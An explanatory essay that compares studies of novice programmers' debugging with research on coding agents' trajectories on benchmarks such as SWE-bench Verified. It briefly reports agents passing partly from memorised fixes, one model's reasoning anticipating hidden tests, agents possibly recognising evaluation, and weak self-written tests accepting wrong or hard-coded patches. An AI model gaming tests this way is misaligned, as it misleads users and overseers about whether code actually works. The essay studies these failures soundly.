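# What studies of novice programmers' debugging predict about the failures of coding agents

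## How debugging is studied in students and in coding agents

Debugging is finding and correcting the cause of a program's wrong behaviour. Psychologists and teachers have studied how people program since the 1970s. Robins, Rountree and Rountree (2003) reviewed that research in *Learning and Teaching Programming* and repeated its usual estimate that a novice takes about ten years to become an expert. A novice is a person in the first year or so of learning to program, though the definition varies slightly between studies. People who watch novices debug repeatedly report that they edit code at random, abandon correct ideas, or misread error messages.

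Since about 2023, coding agents have done some debugging too. A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to finish a programming task. Some of their failures look a lot like a beginner's, though the causes may or may not be similar. The practical question is whether decades of research on students can help predict how an agent will behave when no person checks its steps. Answering it requires comparing two bodies of evidence that researchers collected in very different ways.

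### The debugging cycle

Accounts of good debugging usually describe a cycle. Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly (2023), in *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging*, use a version by the computer scientist Andreas Zeller. The programmer first observes a failure, meaning a difference between what the program does and what it should do. The programmer then proposes a cause, tests it by collecting more observations, and revises it until it fits them. Finally, the programmer corrects the program and checks the correction. Spörer and Michaeli (2025), in *Investigating Debugging Processes*, compared models of debugging going back to the 1970s and concluded that they all reduce to roughly these steps.

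A hypothesis is a claim about what causes a bug, specific enough to predict what a test will show. "Something is wrong with the loop" is too vague to predict a test's result, so it isn't a hypothesis.

Take a function that should average a list of marks:

```
def average(marks):
    total = 0
    i = 1
    while i < len(marks):
        total = total + marks[i]
        i = i + 1
    return total / len(marks)
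```

Python counts positions in a list from zero, so a loop that starts at position 1 starts at the second mark. Given the marks 7, 6 and 8, the function adds 6 and 8, divides 14 by 3 and returns 4.67 instead of 7. A programmer who notices the error might hypothesize that the loop skips the first mark. If so, changing that mark from 7 to 100 will leave the output at 4.67. The output will rise if the function instead adds up every mark but divides by the wrong number. The programmer runs the function with the changed mark and the output stays at 4.67, so the programmer starts the loop at 0 and checks the result. The original marks now give 7, and the marks 100, 6 and 8 give 38, which are the correct averages.

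Suppose a student instead changes the last line, more or less on a whim, so that the function divides by one less than the number of marks. The output is now correct, since 14 divided by 2 is 7, but the program is still broken. The marks 100, 6 and 8 would also give 7. A change made without a hypothesis that predicts its effect is a random edit, and education researchers call the habit of making such edits tinkering. This edit happened to remove the symptom, but the root cause, the place and reason at which the program first goes wrong, is still in the third line.

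The cycle is an ideal that even experts don't follow exactly. According to *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026), professionals mostly reason their way through uncertainty and speculation, and spend less effort testing well-formed hypotheses than the teaching literature suggests. So a student or an agent that skips a step is not necessarily behaving like a novice, since that depends on which step it is and the consequences of skipping it.

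### How researchers study students

Researchers can't observe a student's hypothesis directly, so they have to infer it from what the student says or does. Spörer and Michaeli reviewed 36 studies of student debugging, the oldest from 1986, and counted 12 kinds of data, of which screen recordings were the most common. They found no method of analysis that two different research groups had used, which makes it risky to pool the studies' numbers.

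In a think-aloud study, students say what they are thinking while they work. Whalley and colleagues recruited 13 volunteers from a first-year Python course of 103 students at a New Zealand university. A laboratory class had taught the students a debugging process some weeks before the individual sessions, which lasted about an hour. One researcher talked to the student while another took notes, and a student who went quiet for more than a minute was reminded to keep talking. The warm-up program had a loop that stopped one character too early, a bug similar to the averaging bug. The students then worked on a vote-counting function with two errors and up to three versions of a larger program that summarises rainfall records, the last of which had five bugs. They also received test cases that showed each program failing.

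All 13 students completed the warm-up, but only one finished everything. Whalley and colleagues then analysed three of the 13 in depth: the student who finished, one who solved every problem he had time to start, and one who solved nothing beyond the warm-up. They chose the last over two others who had each solved one problem, because his spoken English was better and the method depends on speech.

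Thinking aloud reveals things that leave no trace in the code. Whalley and colleagues heard students form a hypothesis and then saw them go back to reading the program without running anything to test it. But a sample of three men from one course can't show how common any behavior is. Talking may also change how students debug. Some professional programmers explain their code to a rubber duck because saying it out loud helps, and for this reason Whalley and colleagues suspect that bad habits were rarer in their sessions than in ordinary work.

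Studies that use logs can cover more students, but in less depth. In *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python*, Gale and Sentance (2025) gave five faulty programs to 73 students aged about 12 to 14. The online editor saved a copy of the program each time a student ran it, along with the time and any error message. Other studies save a copy at each compilation, the step that translates a program before it can run, or at each submission to an automatic grader. Gale replayed the resulting 322 attempts run by run and sorted the changes into categories. Sentance independently coded a sample of 45 attempts. Their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the categories are usable but not clear-cut.

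Gale and Sentance acknowledge that such a log captures how a program changed but not why. If a student changes the divisor in the averaging function, the logged edit looks the same whether the student had a wrong hypothesis or none. The analysis also omits anything a student typed and deleted between two runs. Their coding marks only whether a behaviour occurred in an attempt, so undoing one change counts the same as undoing ten. They suspect that many of the edits stem from fragile knowledge, which a learner partly has but cannot reliably recall or apply. That is plausible, but the log can't confirm it. Spörer and Michaeli go further and argue that snapshots of this kind are unfit for studying the whole cycle, because students form and test hypotheses in the gaps between them. Records of every action in the editor would fill those gaps, but only two of their 36 studies had such records.

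Whalley's group and Gale and Sentance both planted the bugs themselves. With planted bugs, the researcher knows the root cause in advance and every student faces the same one. But students must first make sense of someone else's program, which they don't have to do with their own. Of the 36 studies, 17 used students' own code and 17 used somebody else's. Gale and Sentance also told students how many errors each program contained, which programmers rarely know.

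### What a coding agent does, and how researchers study it

The model inside a coding agent only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, does the rest and supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory. In the most common design, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and a command, and the scaffold executes the command and returns the output to the model for the next turn. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 scaffolds and found this loop at the centre of seven. The number of tools the model can call ranges from none to 37 across the scaffolds. The choice of scaffold also affects performance. On one set of tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

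A trajectory is the step-by-step record of an agent's actions and the output it received. For the averaging function, it could be as short as four steps. The agent opens the file, runs the function on 7, 6 and 8 and gets 4.67, edits the third line, then runs the function again and gets 7. The patch is the set of code changes left at the end. A grader then checks the patch with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. The trick with the divisor would pass a visible test on 7, 6 and 8 but fail a hidden one on 100, 6 and 8.

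Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically graded tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In each task, the agent receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code as it stood before the human fix. The agent's patch must pass all the hidden tests, which include some that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and usually others that passed both before and after.

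Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, such as compiling code or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a self-contained software environment, a test suite and a reference solution, and version 2.0 contains 89 tasks. A run passes only if the environment's final state satisfies the tests, and intermediate steps earn no credit.

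A benchmark reports only whether an agent passed or failed, so researchers who want to know what went wrong must read the trajectories. Some do this by hand. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models of the 2025 generation, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. After filtering, they had 1,794 usable trajectories, of which 1,184 had failed. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the labels, and two people then checked the evidence and settled each one, with agreement between 0.78 and 0.94 on the same kappa scale. The labels included the decisive error, which is the mistake that determined a run's failure, and lock-in, the step after which the run was never seen to recover. Both are judged in hindsight, so recovery after lock-in might have been possible even though it didn't happen.

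The alternative is to label actions with fixed rules. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used a rule-based program to classify each action in 143,209 trajectories from 117 models as a search, an edit, a test run and so on. On a sample of 500 actions, the program matched the consensus of six language models about the main type of action 82.4% of the time. Badertdinov and Golubev did not examine the models' reasoning, so their data, like Gale and Sentance's logs, show what happened but not why.

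### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

An agent's written reasoning, which many trajectories already include, looks like the natural counterpart of a student thinking aloud. It can reveal a lot about how the agent solved a task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines how GPT-5.2 solved a task that should have been nearly impossible. The model's reasoning contained details from the release notes of a later version of the software, followed by the remark "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

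Still, the reasoning is more output from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that selected the next action. A model can write "the loop skips the first mark" because that sentence is common in text about averaging bugs. The words may also affect later output, since they are part of the model's input on the next turn. Bouzenia and Pradel, whose 2025 results Rombaut summarises, checked whether actions fit the stated thoughts and found a mismatch in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps across three agents. That is somewhat reassuring, but a thought can match an action without being the reason for it.

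The agent samples are far larger than the student samples, but the numbers exaggerate the difference because the same agents are run many times. Zhao and colleagues' 1,794 trajectories come from 21 combinations of model and scaffold on 89 tasks, whereas Gale and Sentance studied 73 different students. Agent studies have also often changed the model and the scaffold at the same time. Rombaut points to one that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one scaffold with DeepSeek-V3 in another, so readers cannot tell which of the two caused a difference in behaviour. Zhao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by running every model in every scaffold. Badertdinov and Golubev warn that all their runs come from a single benchmark, where models may recognise that they are being evaluated, so the patterns may not carry over to ordinary use.

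Failure is harder to judge for coding agents than for students with planted bugs. In 2024 OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that developers had screened for fairness, and it became a standard benchmark. In 2026 OpenAI reviewed 138 of these tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One task's tests require a function name that its description never mentions. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem, for some tasks. An agent may therefore fail a task despite writing a correct patch, or pass partly from memory.

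Beginners in 1986 and 2025 used different languages and tools, but they presumably learned in much the same way. Agents have improved so much that findings about them should be reported with the model generation. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench, and by February 2026 the top score on the Verified subset was 80.9%. The two sets of tasks are not identical, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

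### What would count as a successful prediction

Suppose research on students suggests that agents will have a certain fault. The prediction succeeds if the fault, defined as it was for students, occurs in agents' trajectories, occurs at a notable rate, and is associated with failure. The first condition is easy to meet, because almost any behaviour will appear somewhere in a hundred thousand trajectories.

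The rate of a debugging behavior depends heavily on the unit used to count it. In Gale and Sentance's data, 95% of students ran a program before changing it on at least one exercise, but this happened in only 66% of attempts. The gap can be even wider with agents. Zhao and colleagues' trajectories average about 35 steps, and if a fault occurred in 2% of steps at random, roughly half of all runs that long would contain it at least once. Comparisons between students and agents therefore have to use corresponding units.

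Linking faults in the debugging process to failure is the hardest part, because sloppy work often succeeds. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a result by Sahoo and colleagues that 10.7% of the passing runs they evaluated had a deficient process, such as retrying blindly or never verifying the fix. Counting faults only in failed runs would miss these cases, so the comparison has to include successful runs too.

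Even then, a correlation can mislead. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, checked 2,500 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified for warning signs drawn from established debugging practice, including search loops and skipped verification. The signs mainly indicated how difficult the tasks were. A hard task can produce both the looping and the failure without one causing the other. A more convincing test is to compare failed and successful runs of the same agent on the same task and check whether the fault is more common in the failed runs.

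## Random edits

Whether an edit is random depends on what the programmer expected it to do, not on whether it worked. A programmer who starts the averaging loop at 0 because the first mark seems to be missing is not editing randomly, even if the first mark was never missing.

Logs don't record what the programmer expected, so researchers usually infer that edits are random when they are fast, small, early or wrong. But other habits, some of them good practice, produce similar edits.

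### What a random edit is not

A deliberate experiment is an edit a programmer makes to learn something. To find out whether the averaging function skips a mark, the programmer could temporarily change the divisor to 1, so the function returns the total. For the marks 7, 6 and 8, a result of 14 would mean that the loop missed the 7, while 21 would mean that the total is right and the division is wrong. Because this edit makes the program worse and the programmer soon undoes it, anyone counting wrong or reverted edits would count it as a fault.

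A systematic search works through a list of possible fixes and uses a test to find the right one. A student who can't remember whether a loop that prints twelve multiples needs `<` or `<=` can try both and count the lines of output. This works because the list is short and the test is reliable.

A reliable test can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to fix a program. Parvez, Imran and Pallab (2026), in *DEPRO*, built one for competitive programming, where entrants write short programs that must be both correct and fast. GPT-5 first wrote a slow, simple solution to each problem. A script then ran that solution and the faulty program on generated inputs until their answers differed, and GPT-5 used the failing input to attempt a fix, for up to eight rounds. All 13 faulty programs ended up correct, with 64% fewer attempts than when GPT-5 debugged without this help. That figure probably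 overstates the benefit a little, because Parvez and colleagues picked programs that had taken GPT-5 at least two attempts unaided. The method also depends on the simple solution being right.

Repeating a failed action differs from random editing because nothing new is tried. In Gale and Sentance's study of 73 students, 4,809 runs, or 67% of the total, repeated the previous program unchanged. When the program had an error, the median gap between such runs was 0.37 seconds, which looks more like pressing the button repeatedly than guessing at a fix. Rerunning could produce a new result in one exercise, which simulated rock, paper, scissors with random choices and accounted for 86% of the repeated runs of working programs. Even there, students seldom left themselves time to read the output. Unlike a tinkerer, who lacks a hypothesis, an agent that keeps retrying a failed approach may be sticking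 to a wrong one.

### Tinkering in the classroom

In the 1980s, David Perkins and colleagues observed school students programming in LOGO and BASIC. Some students stopped as soon as they ran into difficulty, while others kept changing their code. According to Gale and Sentance, Perkins's group identified two types among those who kept going: extreme movers, who worked too fast for their changes to be intentional, and tinkerers, who made one small change after another, hoping to get the program to work.

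Perkins's group also found that novices are often bad at close tracking, their term for going through code line by line to work out what the computer will do. Robins and colleagues add that some students don't do it even when they know how. This would explain a lot of tinkering. A student who can't trace the averaging loop can't predict what starting it at 0 will do, so even the correct edit would be a guess.

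Perkins's group thought tinkering could be a useful strategy. A student who changes one thing, looks at the result and remembers it may learn how the language works. Tinkering becomes a problem when the student leaves wrong changes in place and adds more on top of them.

The students in Gale and Sentance's study had learned Python at school for at most a year. Each of the study's five programs contained two to four errors. Of the 322 attempts, 142 (44%) ended with a correct program. Eight students corrected every program they attempted, and 26 left at least one error in every program.

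Gale and Sentance sorted what students did into six categories: the first move, positive behaviours, added errors, resolved errors, inconsequential changes and a miscellaneous group. The table gives the main counts.

| Behaviour | Students (of 73) | Attempts (of 322) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the program before changing it | 69 (95%) | 212 (66%) |
| Made the first change on the line named in the error message | 71 (97%) | 257 (80%) |
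| Resolved at least one original error | 66 (90%) | 268 (83%) |
| Added at least one error | 69 (95%) | 245 (76%) |
| Added a syntax error | 63 (86%) | 184 (57%) |
| Made an inconsequential change | 71 (97%) | 209 (65%) |
| Ran an unchanged program again | 69 (95%) | 205 (64%) |

A syntax error breaks the grammar of the language, so the program can't run. An inconsequential change, such as an extra space or a redundant pair of brackets, neither adds nor removes an error. Slightly more students added an error than resolved one, although more attempts resolved an error than added one. Nearly all the behaviour in the positive category was starting on the line given in the error message.

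Students also worked fast. Those who began by running the program did so after a median of 17 seconds and ran it again a median of 22 seconds later. When they changed the program between runs, the median change was two characters.

One student, whom Gale and Sentance call Leandro, reported using "trial and error". His program had a line beginning with `if` that used `=` where Python requires `==`. After seeing an error message about that line, he added a colon directly after `if`, although the line already had one at the end, where it belongs. The line now had two syntax errors, so correcting the original mistake would no longer have made the message go away. Fragile knowledge is a plausible explanation. Leandro seems to have remembered that `if` goes with a colon, but not where to put it.

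Still, the counts probably exaggerate how random the students' edits were. Correcting Leandro's line takes a single character, so small edits were often what the exercises required. Gale and Sentance acknowledge this, and point out that there are far more ways to break such a line than to correct it.

Another result suggests that many students were sometimes reasoning. A logical error lets a program run but makes it do the wrong thing. Of the 73 students, 53 correctly fixed at least one while their program couldn't run, so they couldn't have found that fix by trying changes and watching the output. Some may have been lucky, but it seems likelier that most of them read the code and noticed the mistake.

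Older students seem more methodical when debugging a program without syntax errors. In *Debugging*, Zander, Simon and colleagues (2008) studied 21 students on a second programming course at seven American and British universities. The students first wrote a solution to a typical beginners' problem, then debugged a Java version with faulty logic. Many traced the code, printed intermediate values or tested systematically. Others used few strategies or used them badly. Overall, students only occasionally introduced new bugs. The two studies counted different things, so the contrast with the 95% of school students who added an error is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that poor knowledge of the language causes much of the tinkering.

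### Early edits by coding agents

Nobody has counted random edits in agents by the strict definition, which would require knowing what the model predicted. The closest large study, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), measures how early agents start editing. It analyses 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent paired a scaffold with one or more models, with 8 scaffolds and 14 models in total. Every agent attempted every task once, with minor gaps.

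Fixed rules converted each trajectory into a string of symbols. Each of the 13 possible symbols reflected both an action and its result, so clean edits and edits that caused syntax errors had different symbols, as did passing and failing tests. Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared the agents using rho, a measure of correlation that runs from −1 to +1.

Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer tasks (rho = −0.78), and agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more (rho = +0.68). Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, started editing immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks. An agent with Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, made its first edit at about the ninth step on average and solved more than 78%.

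The share of steps that an agent spent on running tests and similar checks also correlated with the share of tasks it solved, though less strongly (+0.50). One agent, which combined the Trae scaffold with ByteDance's Doubao model, solved 78.5% of tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on checks. A model that usually gets the fix right can evidently do without checks, at least on this benchmark.

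This looks like the classroom finding, but an early edit is only a proxy for a random one. If a bug report names the faulty line, an agent can form a good hypothesis and correct the mistake on its third step. Another agent can read files for nine steps and still guess.

The correlations also partly reflect the strength of the models. The four lowest scores all came from one scaffold, SWE-agent, with models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may both read more before editing and write better fixes, without the reading causing the improvement. The large number of trajectories doesn't help much, because each agent behaved in nearly the same way on every task. Claude 3 Opus, for example, edited immediately whether the eventual fix was simple or complex. For this question there are effectively 19 observations, and arguably fewer, since several agents share a model.

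A more recent result also counts against treating early edits as a warning sign. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on each distinct version. In runs that reached a correct patch on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-6 Luna first edited the source code at a median of step 9, compared with step 36 for Laguna-XS.2, an open model in the same scaffold. GPT-6 Luna's first edit was correct in 80% of those runs, and Laguna's in 70%. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag agents that edit prematurely in their first ten steps. A monitor that flagged every edit in that window would flag at least half of GPT-6 Luna's successful runs.

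### Why failed runs look longer

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that for all 19 agents, failed runs took more steps on average than successful ones, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. Random edits could explain the difference, but so could task difficulty, because agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds.

To control for task difficulty, they compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The relationship then reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks.

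Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that a careful agent and a hasty agent each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones.

| Agent | Steps on an easy task | Easy tasks solved | Steps on a hard task | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Hasty | 25 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

In this example, each agent takes the same number of steps on tasks of equal difficulty whether it succeeds or fails, so run length depends on the task and the agent and doesn't show whether a particular run is going wrong. The careful agent's failures still average 55 steps and its successes about 41, because most of its failures are on hard tasks. The hasty agent shows the same pattern, with about 42 steps for failures and 29 for successes. With both agents' runs combined, the pattern reverses within each difficulty level, because the careful agent, which takes more steps, supplies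 more of the successes. Successful runs average 28 steps and failed ones 26 on the easy tasks, and about 58 and 54 on the hard tasks.

So the reversal doesn't show that working longer helps, either. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task, so they couldn't compare an agent's failures with its own successes on the same task.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

The most striking case in their study does look like tinkering. The task was to stop a function in the web framework Django from losing precision when it formats decimal numbers, which took a one-line fix. GPT-4, from 2023, found the right file but then edited the code repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors in 36 actions, and never ran the project's tests. Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, solved the task in 37 actions with the same scaffold. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit with no syntax errors and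 checked it several times.

GPT-4's run is old and a poor guide to current agents. Even for GPT-4, 28 syntax errors don't prove that it guessed 28 times, since a model that kept botching the same intended edit would leave a similar count. The cause may also differ from a student's, because GPT-4 could write correct Python in other settings, while Leandro apparently didn't know where the colon goes. Mehtiyev and Assunção note that differences between agents' editing tools may have influenced behaviour, and an awkward tool can turn a sensible edit into a broken file.

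Newer agents usually need few attempts. The table shows results from Cim and colleagues for runs that reached a correct patch. Multilingual is a version of SWE-bench covering nine programming languages, and Pro is one with harder tasks.

| Model | Tasks | First edit already correct | Average number of patches tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 80% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 82% | 1.3 |
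| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 66% | 1.7 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 70% | 1.9 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 48% | 2.8 |
| Seed-OSS | Pro | 38% | 3.6 |

Random editing can't produce numbers like these, because a random change to a large project hardly ever fixes the bug. But the table omits runs that never reached a correct patch, and most random editing would presumably be in those runs. Qwen3-Coder reached and kept a correct patch on only 43.8% of the Verified tasks, so its 82% covers fewer than half of its runs. The first edit also succeeds less often on the harder sets. These agents may guess more when a task is too hard for them, but a wrong first edit can just as easily come from a wrong hypothesis.

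Experiments outside full agents have found similar behaviour. Parvez and colleagues took 100 faulty programs that people had submitted to the competition site Codeforces and asked GPT-5 to debug them. It needed 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 3.68 for the people who wrote the programs. The comparison favours the model, since the sample consisted of people who had struggled, and GPT-5 may have seen some of the problems in training. Two competitive programmers who studied the fixes found that GPT-5 tended to make local changes around the failing case and sometimes repeated a fix that hadn't worked. Robins and colleagues describe a similar preference for small local fixes in novices, though good debuggers also make local changes once they know the cause.

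*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes a method that may give a finer measure of pointless editing. It replays an agent's edits and traces each block of changed lines in the final patch to the step that last touched it, so researchers can see when an unneeded change entered the patch. Such changes are the closest equivalent in agents to the students' inconsequential edits. However, the method can't detect a random edit that the agent later undid completely.

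### Does thinking before the first edit help?

If early editing causes failure, making an agent plan before it edits should help. *PAUSE* (2026) tests a similar idea. The system lets an agent investigate as usual and interrupts it just before its first change to the source code. A second model then writes a plan based on what the agent has found, and the agent continues with that plan. With Qwen3-Coder as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose by 16.8%. In a different scaffold, the gain on the Multilingual tasks was 14.7%.

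This is better evidence than a correlation between agents, because the same agent does better when someone changes the process. But it doesn't isolate the effect of pausing, because the plan comes from a different and probably much stronger model, which may supply the correct diagnosis. A fairer test of the classroom advice to stop and think would have the agent write its own plan.

The published *PAUSE* trajectories also leave some doubt about when the guidance arrives. Thupakula (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, found that they lack the file records needed to identify the exact first change. He also ran his own study with Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model from 2024, but only 15 of the 76 runs changed any Python source code, short of the 20 he had planned for. The guidance arrived before the first observed change each time. Thupakula concludes that his data don't show that planning makes repairs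 more correct, though so few usable runs could hardly have settled the question.

### When guessing pays

Random editing can be rational if each guess is likely enough to work. Suppose that each guess, meaning one edit and one test, takes 1 unit of effort and has a probability of 0.02 of fixing the bug. If the programmer undoes every wrong edit before trying the next, the expected number of guesses is 1/0.02, or 50. Suppose also that diagnosing the bug takes 15 units and always reveals the right edit, which takes 1 more to make and test. Diagnosis then takes 16 units in total, much less effort than the 50 expected from guessing. The two would take equal effort on average if each guess had a 1 in 16 chance of working, or about 6%.

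Guessing takes less effort, however, if a student's diagnoses are right only one time in five, because the expected effort of diagnosing until one works is then 16/0.2, or 80. Gale and Sentance similarly say that students who don't know how to fix an error may feel they have little choice but to tinker.

Keeping track of guesses helps too. If only one of 50 possible edits is right, a programmer who works down the list without repeating any will need 25.5 tries on average, about half as many as one who picks at random each time. But a programmer who leaves wrong edits in the program may need far more than 50 tries, because the right edit no longer works on its own.

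The relative effort of guessing and diagnosing may be quite different for an agent. If a test takes a second while diagnosis means reading dozens of files, a guess might take only 0.1 units. Fifty guesses would take 5 units, well below the effort of diagnosis. That assumes the agent can try edits without much new reasoning, but most agents call the model again for every step.

All of this assumes that the test never passes a wrong edit. Suppose instead that 5% of wrong edits pass. Out of 1,000 guesses, the 20 right ones pass, and so do 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 20 of the 69 accepted edits, or about 29%, are right. The weak test also makes guessing look efficient, because an edit passes after about 14.5 tries on average, which is less than the 16 units that diagnosis takes. A programmer who stops at the first pass seems to have saved effort, but will be wrong about 71% of the time.

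The same test is much less of a problem for a programmer who diagnoses first. If half of that programmer's edits are right, about 95% of those that pass will be right. To do as well, the guesser would need a test that lets through only about one wrong edit in a thousand.

The divisor trick in the averaging example is a wrong edit that passes a weak test. Starting the total at 7 instead of 0 is another. It also makes the program return 7 for the marks 7, 6 and 8 without changing the loop.

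Students accept edits like these fairly often. In Gale and Sentance's study, 30 of the 73 students (41%) hard-coded at least one fix, so that the program worked only for the values in the exercise. One program was supposed to compute the volume of a box, but it set the height equal to the depth before the depth had a value. A student called Frida set the height to 25, which is right only until the depth changes.

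Many students judged a fix only by whether the error message went away. The last line of the same program was missing a quotation mark, and a student called Bukayo put one in the wrong place. That removed the syntax error, but the program would now print the word "volume" instead of the number. Fourteen other students made the same first change. Overall, 42 students (58%) removed an error at least once in a way that introduced a logical error.

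Agents usually have better tests than that, but they can't see the hidden tests, so they have to rely on the project's existing tests and any they write themselves. Cim and colleagues cite work by Mohsin and colleagues showing that agents' own tests often accept wrong patches. An agent that guesses until such a test passes can therefore finish quickly with a patch that is probably wrong.

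## Abandoning a correct hypothesis or fix

A programmer can work out what is wrong and still fail to fix it. Some programmers think of the right cause but move on without testing it. Others make the correct change and then undo it, or keep it but break the program with a later edit. In the averaging function, a student might suspect that the loop skips the first mark but never check. The student might also start the loop at 0 and then change it back to 1, or leave it at 0 but later delete the line that adds up the marks.

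Code logs can show undone and broken changes, but not ideas the programmer never typed. Thinking aloud doesn't always reveal those ideas either. Whalley and colleagues often wanted to label a remark in their think-aloud recordings as a hypothesis, but they had so little evidence of what the student was thinking that they eventually dropped the label.

### Ideas that students didn't follow up

Those recordings do contain a few examples. In the warm-up exercise, the weakest of the three students, whom Whalley and colleagues call Hugin, correctly suggested replacing `<` with `<=` but didn't run the corrected code to see whether it worked. He finished the exercise, so he can't have lost the idea for good. On later problems he reverted failed fixes without finding out why they had failed, which makes it easy to throw out a fix that is partly right.

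The strongest student, Djengo, had a similar lapse. One of the rainfall programs printed negative values that it should have removed, so he added print statements to trace them. He stopped just before the faulty line, said "I feel like I'm looking in the wrong place" and went to read other code. A few minutes later he returned to the same function and found the bug. He had given up only a location, not a full hypothesis, but this suggests that good debuggers abandon correct leads too.

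### Undone fixes in a debugging game

The evidence that novices undo correct fixes comes mostly from one small study. In *Understanding Problem Solving Behavior of 6-8 Graders in a Debugging Game*, Liu, Zhi and colleagues (2017) observed 22 students aged about 11 to 14 playing BOTS, a game in which players steer a robot through puzzles by dragging commands into a program. After a tutorial, the students had 45 minutes to repair up to seven faulty programs. The game logged every command they added or deleted and every program run.

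The program in the fourth puzzle had two bugs. Its loop never increased its counter and so ran forever, and some commands outside the loop were missing. Only five students found the missing increment on their first attempt. Four of them then edited the loop they had just fixed, because the program still didn't work. Three students did the same in the sixth puzzle, which also had two bugs.

That makes seven cases, but Liu and colleagues also report an average of 0.27 undone fixes per student, or about six in total. Perhaps one of the seven students edited the fix without undoing it.

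Few students had the opportunity to make the mistake in these six or seven cases, because a student must first make a correct fix and has little reason to undo it unless another bug remains. In the sixth puzzle, 14 students fixed the loop counter on their first attempt, 13 fixed the missing command and 8 fixed both, so 11 had fixed exactly one of the two bugs. If the three students who undid a correct fix were among them, the rate was 3 in 11, compared with 4 in 5 in the fourth puzzle. These numbers are far too small to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that the mistake is fairly common when a second bug hides the effect of the first fix.

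Students who undid correct fixes didn't do measurably worse overall. If anything, they finished sooner, but the correlation with time spent (−0.43) wasn't statistically significant. Stronger students may have had more correct fixes to undo.

There is even less evidence for the related claim that novices delete correct code because it looks suspicious. Whalley and colleagues mention it in their review of earlier work and credit it to Liu and colleagues. The closest behaviour counted in the BOTS study is "massive deletion", in which students deleted large parts of a program, including parts they could have reused. It happened about 1.2 times per student, but a log of deletions can't show whether the students found the code suspicious.

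The think-aloud sessions provide a better example. A student called JoJo suspected an error in some code but could not see one. He deleted the code and wrote his own version, and he considered other causes only when his version behaved exactly like the original.

Later authors tend to repeat these findings without the numbers. For instance, Gale and Sentance list "undoing corrective changes" among the ineffective patterns seen in the BOTS study, but don't mention how few cases there were.

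### Why giving up a right idea can be reasonable

The BOTS students were wrong to undo their fixes, but their mistake was understandable. Suppose the averaging function has a second bug that makes it divide by one more than the number of marks. For the marks 7, 6 and 8, it returns 14/4, or 3.5, when the answer should be 7. Starting the loop at 0 correctly fixes the first bug, but the function then returns 21/4, or 5.25. A student who only checks whether the answer is 7 will see the test fail both before and after the fix.

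How much should that failure count against the hypothesis? Suppose the student was 70% confident that the loop was at fault. If it was, there is a 30% chance that the test will still fail after the fix because of another bug. If it wasn't, the test is certain to fail. In 100 such situations, the loop is at fault in 70, and the test still fails in 21 of those. The test also fails in the 30 situations where the loop was fine. So the loop was at fault in 21 of the 51 failures, or 41%. As a formula:

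(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.41

The student should be less confident, but a 41% chance is much too high to justify discarding the idea. The sensible next step is a test that works despite the other bug. Changing the first mark from 7 to 100 leaves the original function's output at 3.5, but with the loop corrected, the same change raises the output from 5.25 to 28.5. This shows that the loop did skip the first mark and no longer does, so the remaining error must be elsewhere.

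Even a less decisive test would help a lot. Suppose a test gives the predicted result 95% of the time if the hypothesis is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. A positive result would raise the student's confidence from 41% to about 87%. A negative result would lower it to about 4%, where it would be reasonable to give up on the hypothesis.

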